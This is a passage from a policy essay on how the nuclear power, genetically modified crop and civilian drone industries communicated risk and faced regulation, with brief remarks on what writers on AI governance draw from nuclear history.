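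By the time of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, journalists had other ways to frame nuclear power, either as a runaway technology or as an industry that answered to nobody. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* cites a *Time* cover that showed the reactor under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Engineers had underestimated the likelihood of such an accident. About half the core melted, and some 144,000 people left the area. But the containment building held as engineers had expected, very little radioactive material escaped, and later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

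After the accident, one survey found for the first time that more Americans opposed new plants than favoured them. Opposition reached 78 percent in a May 1986 poll, just after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. Gamson and Modigliani treated media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems that influence each other, and did not claim that coverage had caused such changes. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that adapts their method to antinuclear rhetoric, identifies opposing packages throughout the period and concludes that some of this rhetoric never appeared in the media.

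Baumgartner and Jones looked for the turning point by classifying the titles of magazine articles about nuclear power as positive or negative, and did similar work on congressional hearings. Positive titles outnumbered negative ones until the balance reversed in the late 1960s, about a decade before Three Mile Island. A title is a crude measure of an article's tone, but the date agrees with the documentary history. Congressional hearings also became more critical as more committees took up the subject. Wellock describes the Joint Committee as unchallenged until 1970, when environmental politics encouraged rival committees to claim parts of its jurisdiction. In 1971, a federal court ruled that the Commission had read a new environmental law too narrowly. Congress stripped the Joint Committee of its powers in 1977.

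The policy monopoly had therefore collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often blame for the industry's decline. The accident confirmed an account that critics had already established.

### Costs and the French comparison

Reactor orders did not rise and fall with press coverage. American utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, largely because General Electric and Westinghouse were selling complete plants at fixed prices, losing hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Utilities kept ordering reactors after the press turned hostile, and orders peaked at about 40 in 1973. They ordered only four in 1975 and none after 1978, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot explain the collapse in orders.

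The economic explanation fits the dates better. Electricity demand had been doubling every decade, but after the 1973 oil shock it grew much more slowly, while interest rates and construction costs rose. This hurt nuclear plants most because nearly all their cost comes before they sell any power. The Commission had also licensed reactors several times larger than any then operating, which raised difficult safety questions and lengthened its reviews.

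Framing could still have reduced reactor orders by raising costs. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment*, a conservative think tank's case against heavy regulation, blames activists who turned the public against nuclear power and challenged 73 percent of licence applications in court or at hearings. Such challenges cost money, and some of the rules they produced required expensive changes. But utilities placed their record number of orders while the emergency cooling hearings were still in the news. Hostile opinion probably made a bad investment worse. There is much stronger evidence that the Commission's loss of credibility led to its break-up than that it caused utilities to stop ordering reactors.

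The French state also promoted nuclear power and vouched for its safety, but the result was very different. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985) put the reactors' share of French electricity at about half. That share later passed 75 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent in the United States. France began its large programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament and built standardised reactors for a single state-owned utility. Opponents had fewer courts, committees and regional governments to appeal to than in the United States. But France also had fewer alternatives to nuclear power. American utilities could turn to vast reserves of coal and gas and to large hydroelectric plants, according to a policy paper from Ifri, a French research institute. The comparison shows that official reassurance does not always end in collapse, but not how much of the difference was due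 to closed institutions and how much to scarce fuel.

### Support returns, and so does some promotion

American opinion has since recovered. In 2025 Gallup found that 61 percent of adults favoured using nuclear energy, and the Pew Research Center found that 59 percent favoured building more plants, up from 43 percent in 2020. But trust in the industry may lag behind. *A social license for nuclear technologies* (Hoedl, 2019) cites psychological research suggesting that lost trust returns slowly, if at all. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) still ranked public opposition among the main obstacles to new plants. Even with majority support nationally, a proposed plant can face determined opponents nearby.

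Politicians have meanwhile asked the regulator to pay more attention to the industry's growth. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and to finish revising its regulations by November 2026. Unlike the old Atomic Energy Commission, the agency does not sponsor reactors. But if an accident followed a rushed approval, people would again ask whether the regulator had put the industry's progress before safety.

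### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

Nuclear history has become a common source of lessons for AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Many concern nuclear weapons, including early plans for international control, arms races and treaty inspections. A newer group covers power plant regulation. Several works in this group recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate to oversee AI companies, and one uses nuclear liability law as a model for paying for an AI catastrophe.

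Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology object that AI is software, develops quickly and has uses throughout the economy. They add that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at the start. No event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's dangers. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

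The civilian nuclear industry is a closer comparison than the bomb for studying early accounts of risk, because its promoters had to persuade people to live near reactors. The history of Price-Anderson shows a problem that anyone copying its liability scheme could face. A government needs an estimate of the worst case to set a cap, and in 1965 the officials who needed that estimate to protect the industry also had the most reason to hide it.

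## Commercial silence: genetically modified crops

Companies began selling genetically modified (GM) crops in the mid-1990s. Most of the early crops carried an added gene that let them survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Monsanto, the American chemical company that led the industry, had already been discussing the risks with officials for years, and had begun by asking for regulation. Yet the companies have a reputation for silence, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which talked constantly about reactor safety. The usual account, that they put a new kind of food on the shelves without telling anyone and that critics got to describe it first, is partly true of what shoppers heard.

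### Monsanto asks for rules

In late 1986 four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush at the White House. The Reagan administration was cutting regulation in most industries, and Monsanto had no GM food to sell yet. "We told him that we have to be regulated," one of them, Leonard Guarraia, recalled. *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), a *New York Times* investigation based on company records, court documents and interviews, reports that the executives thought government rules would reassure a nervous public. Without rules, they thought, wary consumers could ruin a multibillion-dollar investment.

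Monsanto therefore wanted reassurance to come from the government. A draft strategy from October 1986 also proposed recruiting environmental and consumer groups as regular advisers and getting biotechnology endorsed in both parties' 1988 election platforms. Former executives said they had been confident the food was safe overall but had recognised that allergens, unknown toxins and environmental effects were real concerns. Earle Harbison, then the company's president, expected it to take at least ten years to win people over.

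Shoppers heard little of this, but they did hear about a growth hormone, made by genetically altered bacteria, that raises cows' milk production. Monsanto chose the hormone as its first biotechnology product for farmers because it was the closest to ready. Some executives objected because they expected trouble with anything that children drink. The activist Jeremy Rifkin joined farmers worried about milk prices in a national campaign against the hormone, and several dairy states moved to ban it.

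The new rules did not always reassure people either. In 1987 a company called Advanced Genetic Sciences tested bacteria meant to protect strawberry and potato plants from frost. The Environmental Protection Agency made it register the bacteria as a pesticide, with frost as the pest, and the scientists had to wear protective suits and respirators while spraying. Broadcasters showed the pictures around the world. American critics had a large audience and an alarming image years before the first GM crop reached a supermarket.

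### Judging the product and not the process

In June 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new law or agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took responsibility for food, the Department of Agriculture for field trials, and the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides, including those a plant makes for itself. Monsanto had lobbied for such an arrangement, but the visit to Bush came some months later, so it can't explain the framework.

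The framework's main principle was that agencies should judge a product, not the process used to make it. Suppose one breeder inserts a gene to make a soybean tolerate a weedkiller, and another gets the same tolerance by conventional breeding. Both plants could spread the trait to weeds, and both have to be safe to eat. Under this principle, a regulator asks the same questions about both plants rather than requiring special approval for the first because of how the breeder made it.

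Supporters of the product rule point out that older methods, such as irradiating seeds to cause mutations, can alter many genes at random and need no special approval. Opponents reply that a new technique may have unfamiliar side effects, so an agency can't know whether a plant is ordinary until it has examined it. The rule also narrowed what regulators considered, since none of the three agencies was responsible for asking whether people wanted GM food or who would profit from it.

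In the early 1990s Harbison retired, and Robert Shapiro, who had become head of Monsanto's agricultural division in 1990, dropped the company's slow consultation with outside groups. In May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced that GM products would get the same oversight as any others "instead of being hampered by unnecessary regulation". Under the FDA's new policy, companies were responsible for the safety of their own products and needed formal approval only if they added a substance that differed significantly from those already in food. The FDA would require a label if a food had changed in some important way, for instance by gaining an allergen, but not simply because it was GM. Officials thought a general label would wrongly imply a danger.

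Some of the agency's scientists objected. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, wrote that "there is no data to back up their contention", referring to the industry's belief that there were no worrying unintended effects. Gerald Guest, who directed the agency's veterinary centre, wanted tests and a government review of every GM food before it went on sale. Companies gave the FDA their safety data voluntarily, so the lack of a legal requirement probably changed the science very little. But without one, companies did not get the official approval that Monsanto had wanted in 1986.

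Rifkin called the 1992 policy "the turning point" and told the newspaper that compulsory tests and labels would have made it harder to mobilise opposition. Several former Monsanto executives also blamed the change of strategy. They all had reasons to see it that way, since Rifkin was describing the success of his own campaign and the executives had designed the plan that their successors abandoned. That plan was never tested on the sale of a GM food, and it had not prevented the campaign over milk.

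### Unlabelled soybeans arrive in Europe

European governments had chosen to regulate genetically modified organisms because of how they were made, and a 1990 directive required approval before anyone could release one. In 1996 the European Union approved imports of Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybean, and the first harvest arrived that autumn. GM beans made up only about 2 percent of the American crop, but grain handlers mixed them with the rest, and manufacturers put soy ingredients in more than half of processed foods. European retailers asked for separate shipments. American exporters refused, saying that the beans were equivalent to conventional ones and that separating them would be expensive. Greenpeace staged protests at the ports.

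This silence was unusual because the approval was public, and anyone who followed the subject knew the beans were coming. The sellers withheld the information shoppers needed to avoid them.

A British product shows that this mattered. In February 1996 two supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes developed by Zeneca. It was clearly labelled as GM and cost less than ordinary purée. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans before the shops withdrew it in 1999. The label mentioned no risks, but shoppers could see what they were buying, could refuse it, and paid less if they chose it. The soybeans offered them none of this, and the savings went to farmers.

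The soybeans also arrived during a food scandal. For years British ministers had insisted that people could not catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, from beef. In March 1996 they announced that some people probably had. Priest (2009), in *Risk Communication for Nanobiotechnology*, says this attempt to persuade people to accept expert views without much thought backfired, and argues that it later helped lead the public to reject experts on vaccines. In 1997, anyone who said GM food was safe risked sounding like those ministers.

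Critics already had the word "Frankenfood," which Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined in a letter to *The New York Times* in June 1992, in response to the FDA's new policy. British tabloids took it up later in the decade. In Entman's terms, the word defines a problem (unnatural food), suggests a culprit (the reckless scientist) and conveys a moral judgment. But it proposes no remedy, so people who wanted labels and people who wanted a ban could both use it.

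In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on television that rats fed on GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. The potatoes carried a gene from snowdrops and were not on sale. The institute suspended Pusztai and later ended his employment. When a group of scientists publicly took his side the following February, the story became about suppression as well as food. Birks (2000), in *GM Foods*, dates the peak of the sensational British headlines to ten days that month. In June 1999 the Royal Society concluded that the experiment was too flawed to show any harm, but by then major retailers were refusing GM products.

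Meanwhile, in the summer of 1998, Monsanto spent about £1 million on British newspaper advertisements that promoted GM food, acknowledged that many people disagreed and told readers how to contact the company's opponents. Priest notes that research since the Second World War has shown that messages giving both sides persuade most audiences better, especially those who will hear the other side anyway. The campaign still failed. That autumn Greenpeace released a leaked memo in which Monsanto's own pollster, Stanley Greenberg, described an "ongoing collapse" of British support. The Advertising Standards Authority later upheld several complaints about the advertisements. The campaign may have reduced support further by drawing attention to GM food, but Pusztai's broadcast came during the same period, so nobody can separate the two effects.

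### Supermarkets act first, then governments

Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), attribute much of the campaigners' success to the structure of the food business. A few large chains dominated British grocery shopping and sold many products under their own names. A scare about one ingredient could damage a whole chain's reputation, while cheaper soybeans gained it almost nothing. The frozen-food retailer Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own brand in 1998, and its larger competitors followed. As long as supermarkets feared losing customers to one another, campaigners did not need to convince a parliament, or even most of the public.

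European governments also stopped approving new GM crops after 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The pause, known as a de facto moratorium because no law imposed it, lasted until 2004. Farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the worldwide area grew from 4 million acres in 1996 to more than 100 million in 2000, by which time over half of American soybeans were GM.

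The EU then rewrote its laws. A 2001 directive tightened the assessment of environmental risks, required companies to monitor crops after approval and limited each approval to ten years. Two regulations in 2003 required records at every stage of the supply chain, and labels on food made from GM crops even when no altered DNA remained in it. Oil from GM soybeans therefore needs a label, although it may be chemically identical to ordinary soybean oil. Accidental traces of approved GM crops are exempt up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient.

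### What Europeans thought of the crops

The Eurobarometer, a survey the European Commission has run since the 1970s, asked people in successive rounds whether GM food should be encouraged. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) compares the answers across countries. The table gives the percentage who agreed, among those with an opinion, in eight of those countries.

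| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Denmark | 33 | 33 | 35 | 31 | 32 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

Interviewers carried out the 1996 round in the autumn, just as the soybeans were arriving and about six months after the British government's announcement about BSE. Half of British respondents with an opinion still supported GM food. BSE may have made people readier to believe the worst, but it had not by itself turned them against these crops. Support fell steeply in Britain, France and Greece between 1996 and 1999, during the fight over unlabelled food. In Austria and Denmark, support was already low and opposition strong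 before Monsanto had sold anything that could provoke it.

*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) measured optimism about biotechnology as a whole, as the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists among people with an opinion. In Britain the index fell from 47 in 1993 to 26 in 1996, and then to 5 in 1999. The soybeans can have caused little, if any, of the first drop. By 2005 the index had recovered to 50, but support for GM food had not recovered. Whatever lasting damage the controversy did was to support for GM food, with little effect on support for medical biotechnology.

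Even so, fear of the risks may not be the main reason for this. Many Europeans in the 2005 survey thought gene therapy was risky but supported it anyway, because they could see what it was for. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, suggested that people rejected GM food less because they thought it dangerous than because they saw no benefit in it. Some respondents seemed to reject it for lack of a benefit, whatever they believed about the danger. If so, it would not have helped Monsanto much to be franker about the risks. A cheaper or better product might have helped more, as Zeneca's tomatoes did for a while.

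Public hostility to GM food did not always lead to strict laws either. In 2005 Canadians held views on GM food much like those of Europeans, but Canada grew the crops widely and did not require companies to label them.

### Critics' opportunity or Europe's institutions

The case for blaming silence rests mostly on timing. British support was high until shoppers learned that they had been eating GM soy without being told, and a labelled product sold well in the same shops in the same year. Thomas Urban, the retired head of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, thought the industry should have demanded labels to present itself as the consumer's friend. On this view, Monsanto left the public explanation to others when it was easiest to provide, then paid for advertisements after people had formed opinions. That fits the experiments in which people with clear opinions interpreted new facts to suit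 those opinions.

The rival explanation is that Europe would have regulated strictly anyway. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that each country had its own way of deciding which scientific claims to trust. American officials tended to treat biotechnology as a source of products, British officials as a process with its own hazards, and Germans as a programme through which the state and science might reshape society. These habits were visible in the 1980s, and the European directive of 1990 came six years before the soybeans arrived.

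Other scholars stress events and interests. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, the policy scholar Moore traced much of Europe's resistance to a loss of confidence in science after events with no direct link to genetic engineering. Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, in a paper summarised by *Just Food*, likewise saw BSE as a "political window" for opponents of the crops, and added that Europe had less to lose by refusing them. In 1996–97 the EU had about 485 biotechnology companies with 39,000 employees, while the United States had some 1,300 with 153,000.

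Silence is unlikely to have given Europe its regulations, because European governments had already decided in the 1990 directive that GM organisms needed special approval, before Monsanto dropped its consultations and before critics had much of a European audience. But the directive did not itself impose a moratorium. It allowed the soybeans in, and governments applied it much more severely after 1998. The refusal to separate and label the beans probably explains some of that change, along with BSE and competition among supermarkets. The case that silence about risks in particular had much effect is weaker. Monsanto could have labelled its soybeans without mentioning any danger, and there is no evidence that a warning would have increased sales.

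Monsanto lost most of the European market, but not because its critics were right about the danger. Its main claim about food safety has held up well. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found nothing to show that the GM foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

### The rules in 2026

Europe has begun to adopt the product rule. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that plants made with newer gene-editing methods fell under the old GMO laws, even when the result resembled a natural mutation. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted it on 17 June 2026. It will apply from 17 July 2028. The law covers plants in which breeders have edited the existing DNA at a chosen point or added genes from species that could crossbreed with the plant. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under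 the old laws.

The new law sorts edited plants into two categories. If a plant has only a few changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced, breeders can have it verified as category 1 and then sell it much like any other plant. Plants with more complex changes go into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide can't enter category 1, however small the change. Monsanto sold these two traits first, so the old controversy still has some influence on the law.

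Its critics have also returned to the 1996 complaint. Inf'OGM, a French publication that opposes deregulation, objects that category 1 plants will need no risk assessment and that sellers will have to label only the seed, so shoppers, unlike farmers, will not be able to tell what the plant is.

American law has moved slowly in the other direction, towards requiring companies to tell shoppers how they make their food. In 2000 traces of StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had not approved for people to eat, turned up in taco shells and many other foods. The recalls and lost trade cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, though nobody documented any harm to health, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Issues in the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants and Animals*. Even so, Congress did not require labels until 2016, when Vermont's labelling law was taking effect and food companies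 wanted a single national rule.

The Department of Agriculture set out the details in the Agricultural Marketing Service's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), after receiving more than 112,000 responses to a list of preliminary questions. Companies had to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, but not highly refined ones, such as sugar or oil, in which tests could detect no altered genetic material. Retailers and campaigners sued. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that failing to detect the material does not show that a food contains none (University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture, *9th Circuit Court tells USDA’s Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*). The department must rewrite the standard by 2028, and many more processed foods may need labels as a result (Zimmerman, 2026, *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after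 court ruling*).

Public opinion of GM food is calmer than in 1999 but not much more favorable. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey on food safety, 27 percent of Europeans picked GM ingredients as one of their main concerns about food, compared with 44 percent who picked antibiotic, hormone or steroid residues in meat. In 2019 and 2020, the Pew Research Center asked people in 20 countries directly whether GM food was safe to eat. In the median country, 48 percent said it was unsafe and 13 percent said it was safe. Americans had been eating it for more than twenty years by then, but 38 percent still called it unsafe, compared with 27 percent who called it safe.

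## Silence, then a late code of conduct: civilian drones

In 2012 almost nobody except hobbyists could fly a drone in the United States without special permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which worried about crashes and collisions. Only about 300 permits were in force. Companies hoping to sell drones to farmers, film crews and police forces needed new rules to have much of a market. They lobbied Congress hard for them but said little to the public about what people might do with a cheap flying camera.

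### The industry helps write a law

The industry's main trade group was the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), whose members included Boeing and Northrop Grumman. In February 2012 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to open American airspace to drones by September 2015 and to set up six test sites. Brookings' *Baby Steps*, an article from that summer, puts the cost of lobbying Congress at $2.3 million and notes that AUVSI took credit for the exact wording. According to AMERICAblog's *Drone Industry wrote the legislation governing domestic drone use* (2012), a hostile account on a partisan blog, AUVSI had boasted in a leaked slide presentation that "our suggestions were often taken word-for-word". Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to their own members, so the boast does not prove that AUVSI wrote the law.

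The same slides listed civil liberties among the industry's challenges and predicted that civil uses, including "suspect tracking" by police, would soon overtake military ones. AUVSI's lobbyists thus knew that surveillance could become a political problem, but many of the people they represented apparently did not. In a survey a few years earlier, 60 percent of AUVSI's key stakeholders had expected "no" social, ethical or moral problems from unmanned systems.

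In May 2012 AUVSI's president, Michael Toscano, wrote to the transportation secretary asking for faster work on a small-drone rule that the FAA had been considering since 2008 (sUAS News, *AUVSI Presses DOT to Release Small UAS Proposed Rule*, 2012). AUVSI said nothing about privacy while it lobbied, but it wasn't concealing anything, because anyone could see that a drone could carry a camera.

### Critics speak first about privacy

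Two accounts of the privacy risk appeared in December 2011, before the law passed. One was *Protecting Privacy From Aerial Surveillance*, a report by Stanley and Crump (2011) for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They explained that police could already watch people from planes and helicopters, and that the Supreme Court had allowed some of this without a warrant in the 1980s. The expense had kept such surveillance rare, and cheap drones would remove that limit. The ACLU wanted police to use drones only when they expected to find evidence of a specific crime, to get a warrant if a flight would intrude on reasonable expectations of privacy, and to limit how long they kept pictures of identifiable people. Stanley and Crump thought the FAA should protect privacy as part of its duty to protect people on the ground, and they wanted Congress to act if the agency would not or could not.

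The legal scholar Ryan Calo was more hopeful in *The Drone as Privacy Catalyst*. He argued that American privacy law had stalled because modern violations are hard to picture. When Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote their article on the right to privacy in 1890, readers could imagine a journalist photographing a society wedding from the bushes, but few people can imagine two databases merging on a distant server. Calo thought a drone over the garden would make people feel watched, whatever happened to the footage, and that the backlash might force courts and lawmakers to reconsider the doctrines that permitted such surveillance.

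Calo also described how this might not happen. The authorities could bring in drones for large public events and then keep using them, or fly only drones that people on the ground couldn't notice. But Calo thought it more likely that the FAA would relax its restrictions and drones would quickly fill the sky.

The new law brought privacy concerns to a much larger audience. That February, Common Dreams (2012) reported the ACLU's complaint that nothing in the bill dealt with privacy. Charles Krauthammer, a conservative columnist, wanted a total ban and predicted that the first person to shoot down a drone hovering over their house would become a folk hero. Nebraska's members of Congress complained that federal drones were spying on farmers, which was false.

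### Two pages without a penalty

AUVSI published a code of conduct on 2 July 2012, less than five months after the law. Paul McDuffee, who helped draft it, admitted that the industry had "a public relations problem", the Associated Press reported in *Conduct code for unmanned aircraft is unveiled* (2012).

The two-page code covered safety, professionalism and respect. Companies and operators promised to avoid undue risk to people and property, plan for equipment failures, share those plans with the authorities and use trained pilots. They also promised to obey the law and "respect the privacy of individuals". AUVSI conceded that there would be "mishaps and abuses", but it did so to win public trust and asked for no outside safeguard, so the code was reassurance rather than a developer warning.

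Signing was voluntary, and AUVSI set no penalty for breaking the code, not even expulsion. *Baby Steps* points out that a golfer who broke a country club's rules risked more. The code also did not explain what respect for privacy required, so one company could decide that it had to ask permission before filming anyone, and another that it only had to be polite when filming. The code did not mention hacking, although a university team in Texas had recently taken over a drone's navigation system. It also did not say who would be liable after an accident. Voluntary commitments by AI companies later raised similar doubts about enforcement.

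Boeing endorsed the code. Chris Calabrese of the ACLU gave AUVSI credit for mentioning privacy but wanted Congress to step in. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the code contained no enforceable commitments (Los Angeles Times' *Drone trade group adopts guidelines for flying in U.S. airspace*).

Legislators were not satisfied either, and FlightGlobal counted 15 bills in Congress in 2013 that aimed to curb drones. But in a poll that AUVSI released in June 2013, 61 percent of Americans supported commercial drones, and more supported their use in search and rescue (Bellamy (2013), *Polls Show Perception of Unmanned Aircraft Becoming Less Negative*). An industry poll is not ideal evidence, but it suggests that the backlash was strongest among politicians, commentators and campaigners.

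### The argument over the word "drone"

AUVSI also tried to change the vocabulary. At its 2013 convention in Washington, the Wi-Fi password in the press room was "DontSayDrones", as Kelly recounts in *UAV Industry to Journalists*. Toscano said that "drone" made people think of Predator aircraft firing missiles at suspected terrorists, and he preferred "unmanned aerial system" because it reminded people that a human was in control. Jay Stanley (2013) explained in *"Drones" vs "UAVs"* that the ACLU kept using "drone" because people understood that word most directly. Some people in the industry also disagreed with the campaign. Paola Santana, a co-founder of the drone company Matternet, told DroneLife (2014) that the image problem came from what people did with drones, not from their name.

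Experiments support Santana's view. In *A Drone by Any Other Name*, PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018) recruited 877 Americans online, 576 in late 2014 and 301 in late 2015. Each read a short scenario in which the government or a private company was considering how to use drones. The researchers randomly varied what the drones were called, their purpose, who would use them, how autonomous they were, and whether the text stressed gaining a benefit or preventing a harm. Participants rated their support from 1 to 7.

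| Change in the scenario | Difference in support, in points |
|---|---|
| "Unmanned aerial system" instead of "drone" | −0.18 (not significant) |
| "Unmanned aerial vehicle" instead of "drone" | +0.04 (not significant) |
| "Aerial robot" instead of "drone" | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Preventing a harm instead of gaining a benefit | +0.23 |
| Private company instead of government | −0.26 |
| Economic instead of environmental purpose | −0.58 |
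| Security instead of environmental purpose | −1.36 |

The estimates for the names have a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so even "aerial robot", which did best, is unlikely to have raised support by more than about 0.4 points, far less than a change of purpose could. Only 37 percent of participants had heard of unmanned aerial systems, AUVSI's preferred name, while 92 percent had heard of drones. Participants who trusted the user supported the drones much more (a correlation of 0.52). But the researchers did not vary trust, so some people may have trusted the user because they liked the project.

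*Risk perception and the public acceptance of drones* (Clothier, Greer and colleagues, 2015) found much the same in two surveys of the Australian public. The name had a minimal effect on how risky or acceptable people found drones. Respondents were fairly neutral, and judged drones about as risky as piloted aircraft. The researchers thought this was because people knew little about drones, and expected industry communication and media coverage to influence their later opinions. AUVSI may therefore have had an opportunity to influence opinion, but used some of it on the name, which made little difference.

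Neither study can show how years of news about missile strikes had already affected drones' reputation. A different word for drones might have mattered more if the industry had adopted it before the Predator became well known.

### The FAA declines to regulate privacy

In early 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, joined more than 100 organisations and experts in asking the FAA to write privacy rules for drones. The FAA refused in November 2014, saying the petition did not raise an immediate safety concern. But it had already acted on privacy in 2013, when it required the operators of its six test sites to publish privacy policies.

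The FAA published a draft rule for small drones in February 2015 and said that privacy was beyond its scope. EPIC sued. In May 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case because EPIC had challenged the FAA's 2014 refusal too late and the draft rule too early. EPIC sued again once the rule was final. In 2018 the same court held that EPIC lacked standing because it had not shown that the rule would harm the group or its members. Neither ruling decided whether the FAA should have considered privacy.

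Meanwhile, in February 2015, President Obama told an agency in the Commerce Department to bring companies and privacy groups together to agree on voluntary privacy practices for drones. They finished in May 2016, with support from AUVSI, Amazon and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Their document was more specific than the 2012 code. It advised operators to publish a privacy policy, to make a reasonable effort to warn people before filming them, and to avoid deliberately recording people where they could reasonably expect privacy. But it exempted news organisations and had no legal force.

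The final rule for small drones, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016, according to Know Before You Fly's *AUVSI's UAS Advocacy Committee*. It let businesses fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without asking for permission each time. The pilot had to pass a test, keep the drone in sight, fly it in daylight and generally below 400 feet, and avoid people not involved in the flight. The FAA has since relaxed some of these limits. The agency left privacy to other laws and advised pilots to check those of their state.

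Many states had already acted. In 2013 Idaho and Florida required police to get a warrant for most drone surveillance, and Virginia banned nearly all police use for two years. Other states restricted private operators, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with ordinary people's privacy. As PytlikZillig and colleagues recount, Texas legislators limited filming from drones after a private drone operator's pictures showed that a meat plant was dumping blood into a river. California restricted flights over private property after complaints about paparazzi near celebrities' homes.

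AUVSI's silence doesn't explain this patchwork very well. The FAA was treating drones as a safety hazard before AUVSI got its law or the ACLU published its report, and the agency's staff and legal duties mostly concerned aircraft. People who worried about privacy had to persuade an aviation agency to take on a new job. AUVSI benefited from that, but there is little evidence that it arranged it. Congress also didn't pass a general privacy law for phones and websites in those years. If AUVSI had published its code in 2011, federal privacy law would probably look much the same.

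Another clause in the 2012 law, whose effect is easier to trace, barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft flown as a hobby. In December 2015 the FAA nevertheless began requiring hobbyists to register their drones, and in May 2017 a federal court struck down the requirement because of the clause. Congress restored registration seven months later. The early wording bound the agency, but only until legislators had a strong enough reason to change it.

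### National security takes over

By the late 2010s a Chinese company, DJI, dominated the American market, and officials had begun to ask who else might see what its cameras recorded. The US Army told its units to stop using DJI drones in 2017, citing cybersecurity weaknesses. American drone companies were more willing to discuss this danger than the privacy risks of their own products, since a company loses much less by warning about a rival's product than about its own. Testifying for an industry group before a House committee, Lisa Ellman (2023) noted that China had captured the vast majority of the American market and that it used commercial technology for national aims.

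Politicians turned to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve a drone's radio equipment before anyone can sell it. The FCC keeps a "covered list" of equipment that threatens national security and refuses to approve new models on it. The House passed a bill to add DJI, and in August 2024 senators from both parties proposed adding another Chinese maker, Autel Robotics (DroneXL (2024)). That December, Congress gave the government a year to review DJI's equipment. If no security agency cleared it by then, the FCC would have to add it to the list.

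On 22 December 2025, the day before the deadline, the FCC went much further and added all foreign-made drones and their critical components. The FCC will not approve new foreign models for sale unless a security department exempts them. People can keep flying the drones they own, and shops can still sell models the FCC had already approved.

Officials feared attacks as well as spying. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) that cheap commercial and home-made drones were the weapon of choice in conflicts abroad, and that Americans had registered more than a million drones. Ukraine's "Spider Web" operation against Russia used drones that navigated without GPS, so jamming GPS would not have stopped them.

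The ACLU worried about American police and wanted them to get warrants, whereas the national security concern is about foreign manufacturers, which the FCC restricted. A police force that replaces its Chinese drones with American ones satisfies the FCC, even if it continues the same surveillance. Worsening relations with China and the use of drones in war explain the national security concern better than anything AUVSI said or failed to say in 2012.

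The FAA still concentrates on air safety. Its next major rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, which companies need for deliveries and long inspections. AUVSI lobbied for this too. On its behalf, Michael Robbins (2025) complained to Congress that the FAA still had no draft 39 months after receiving an advisory committee's report in March 2022. The draft appeared on 7 August 2025, which gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Matt Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the FAA had not issued it by 3 December and that White House officials had been reviewing the text since 10 July.

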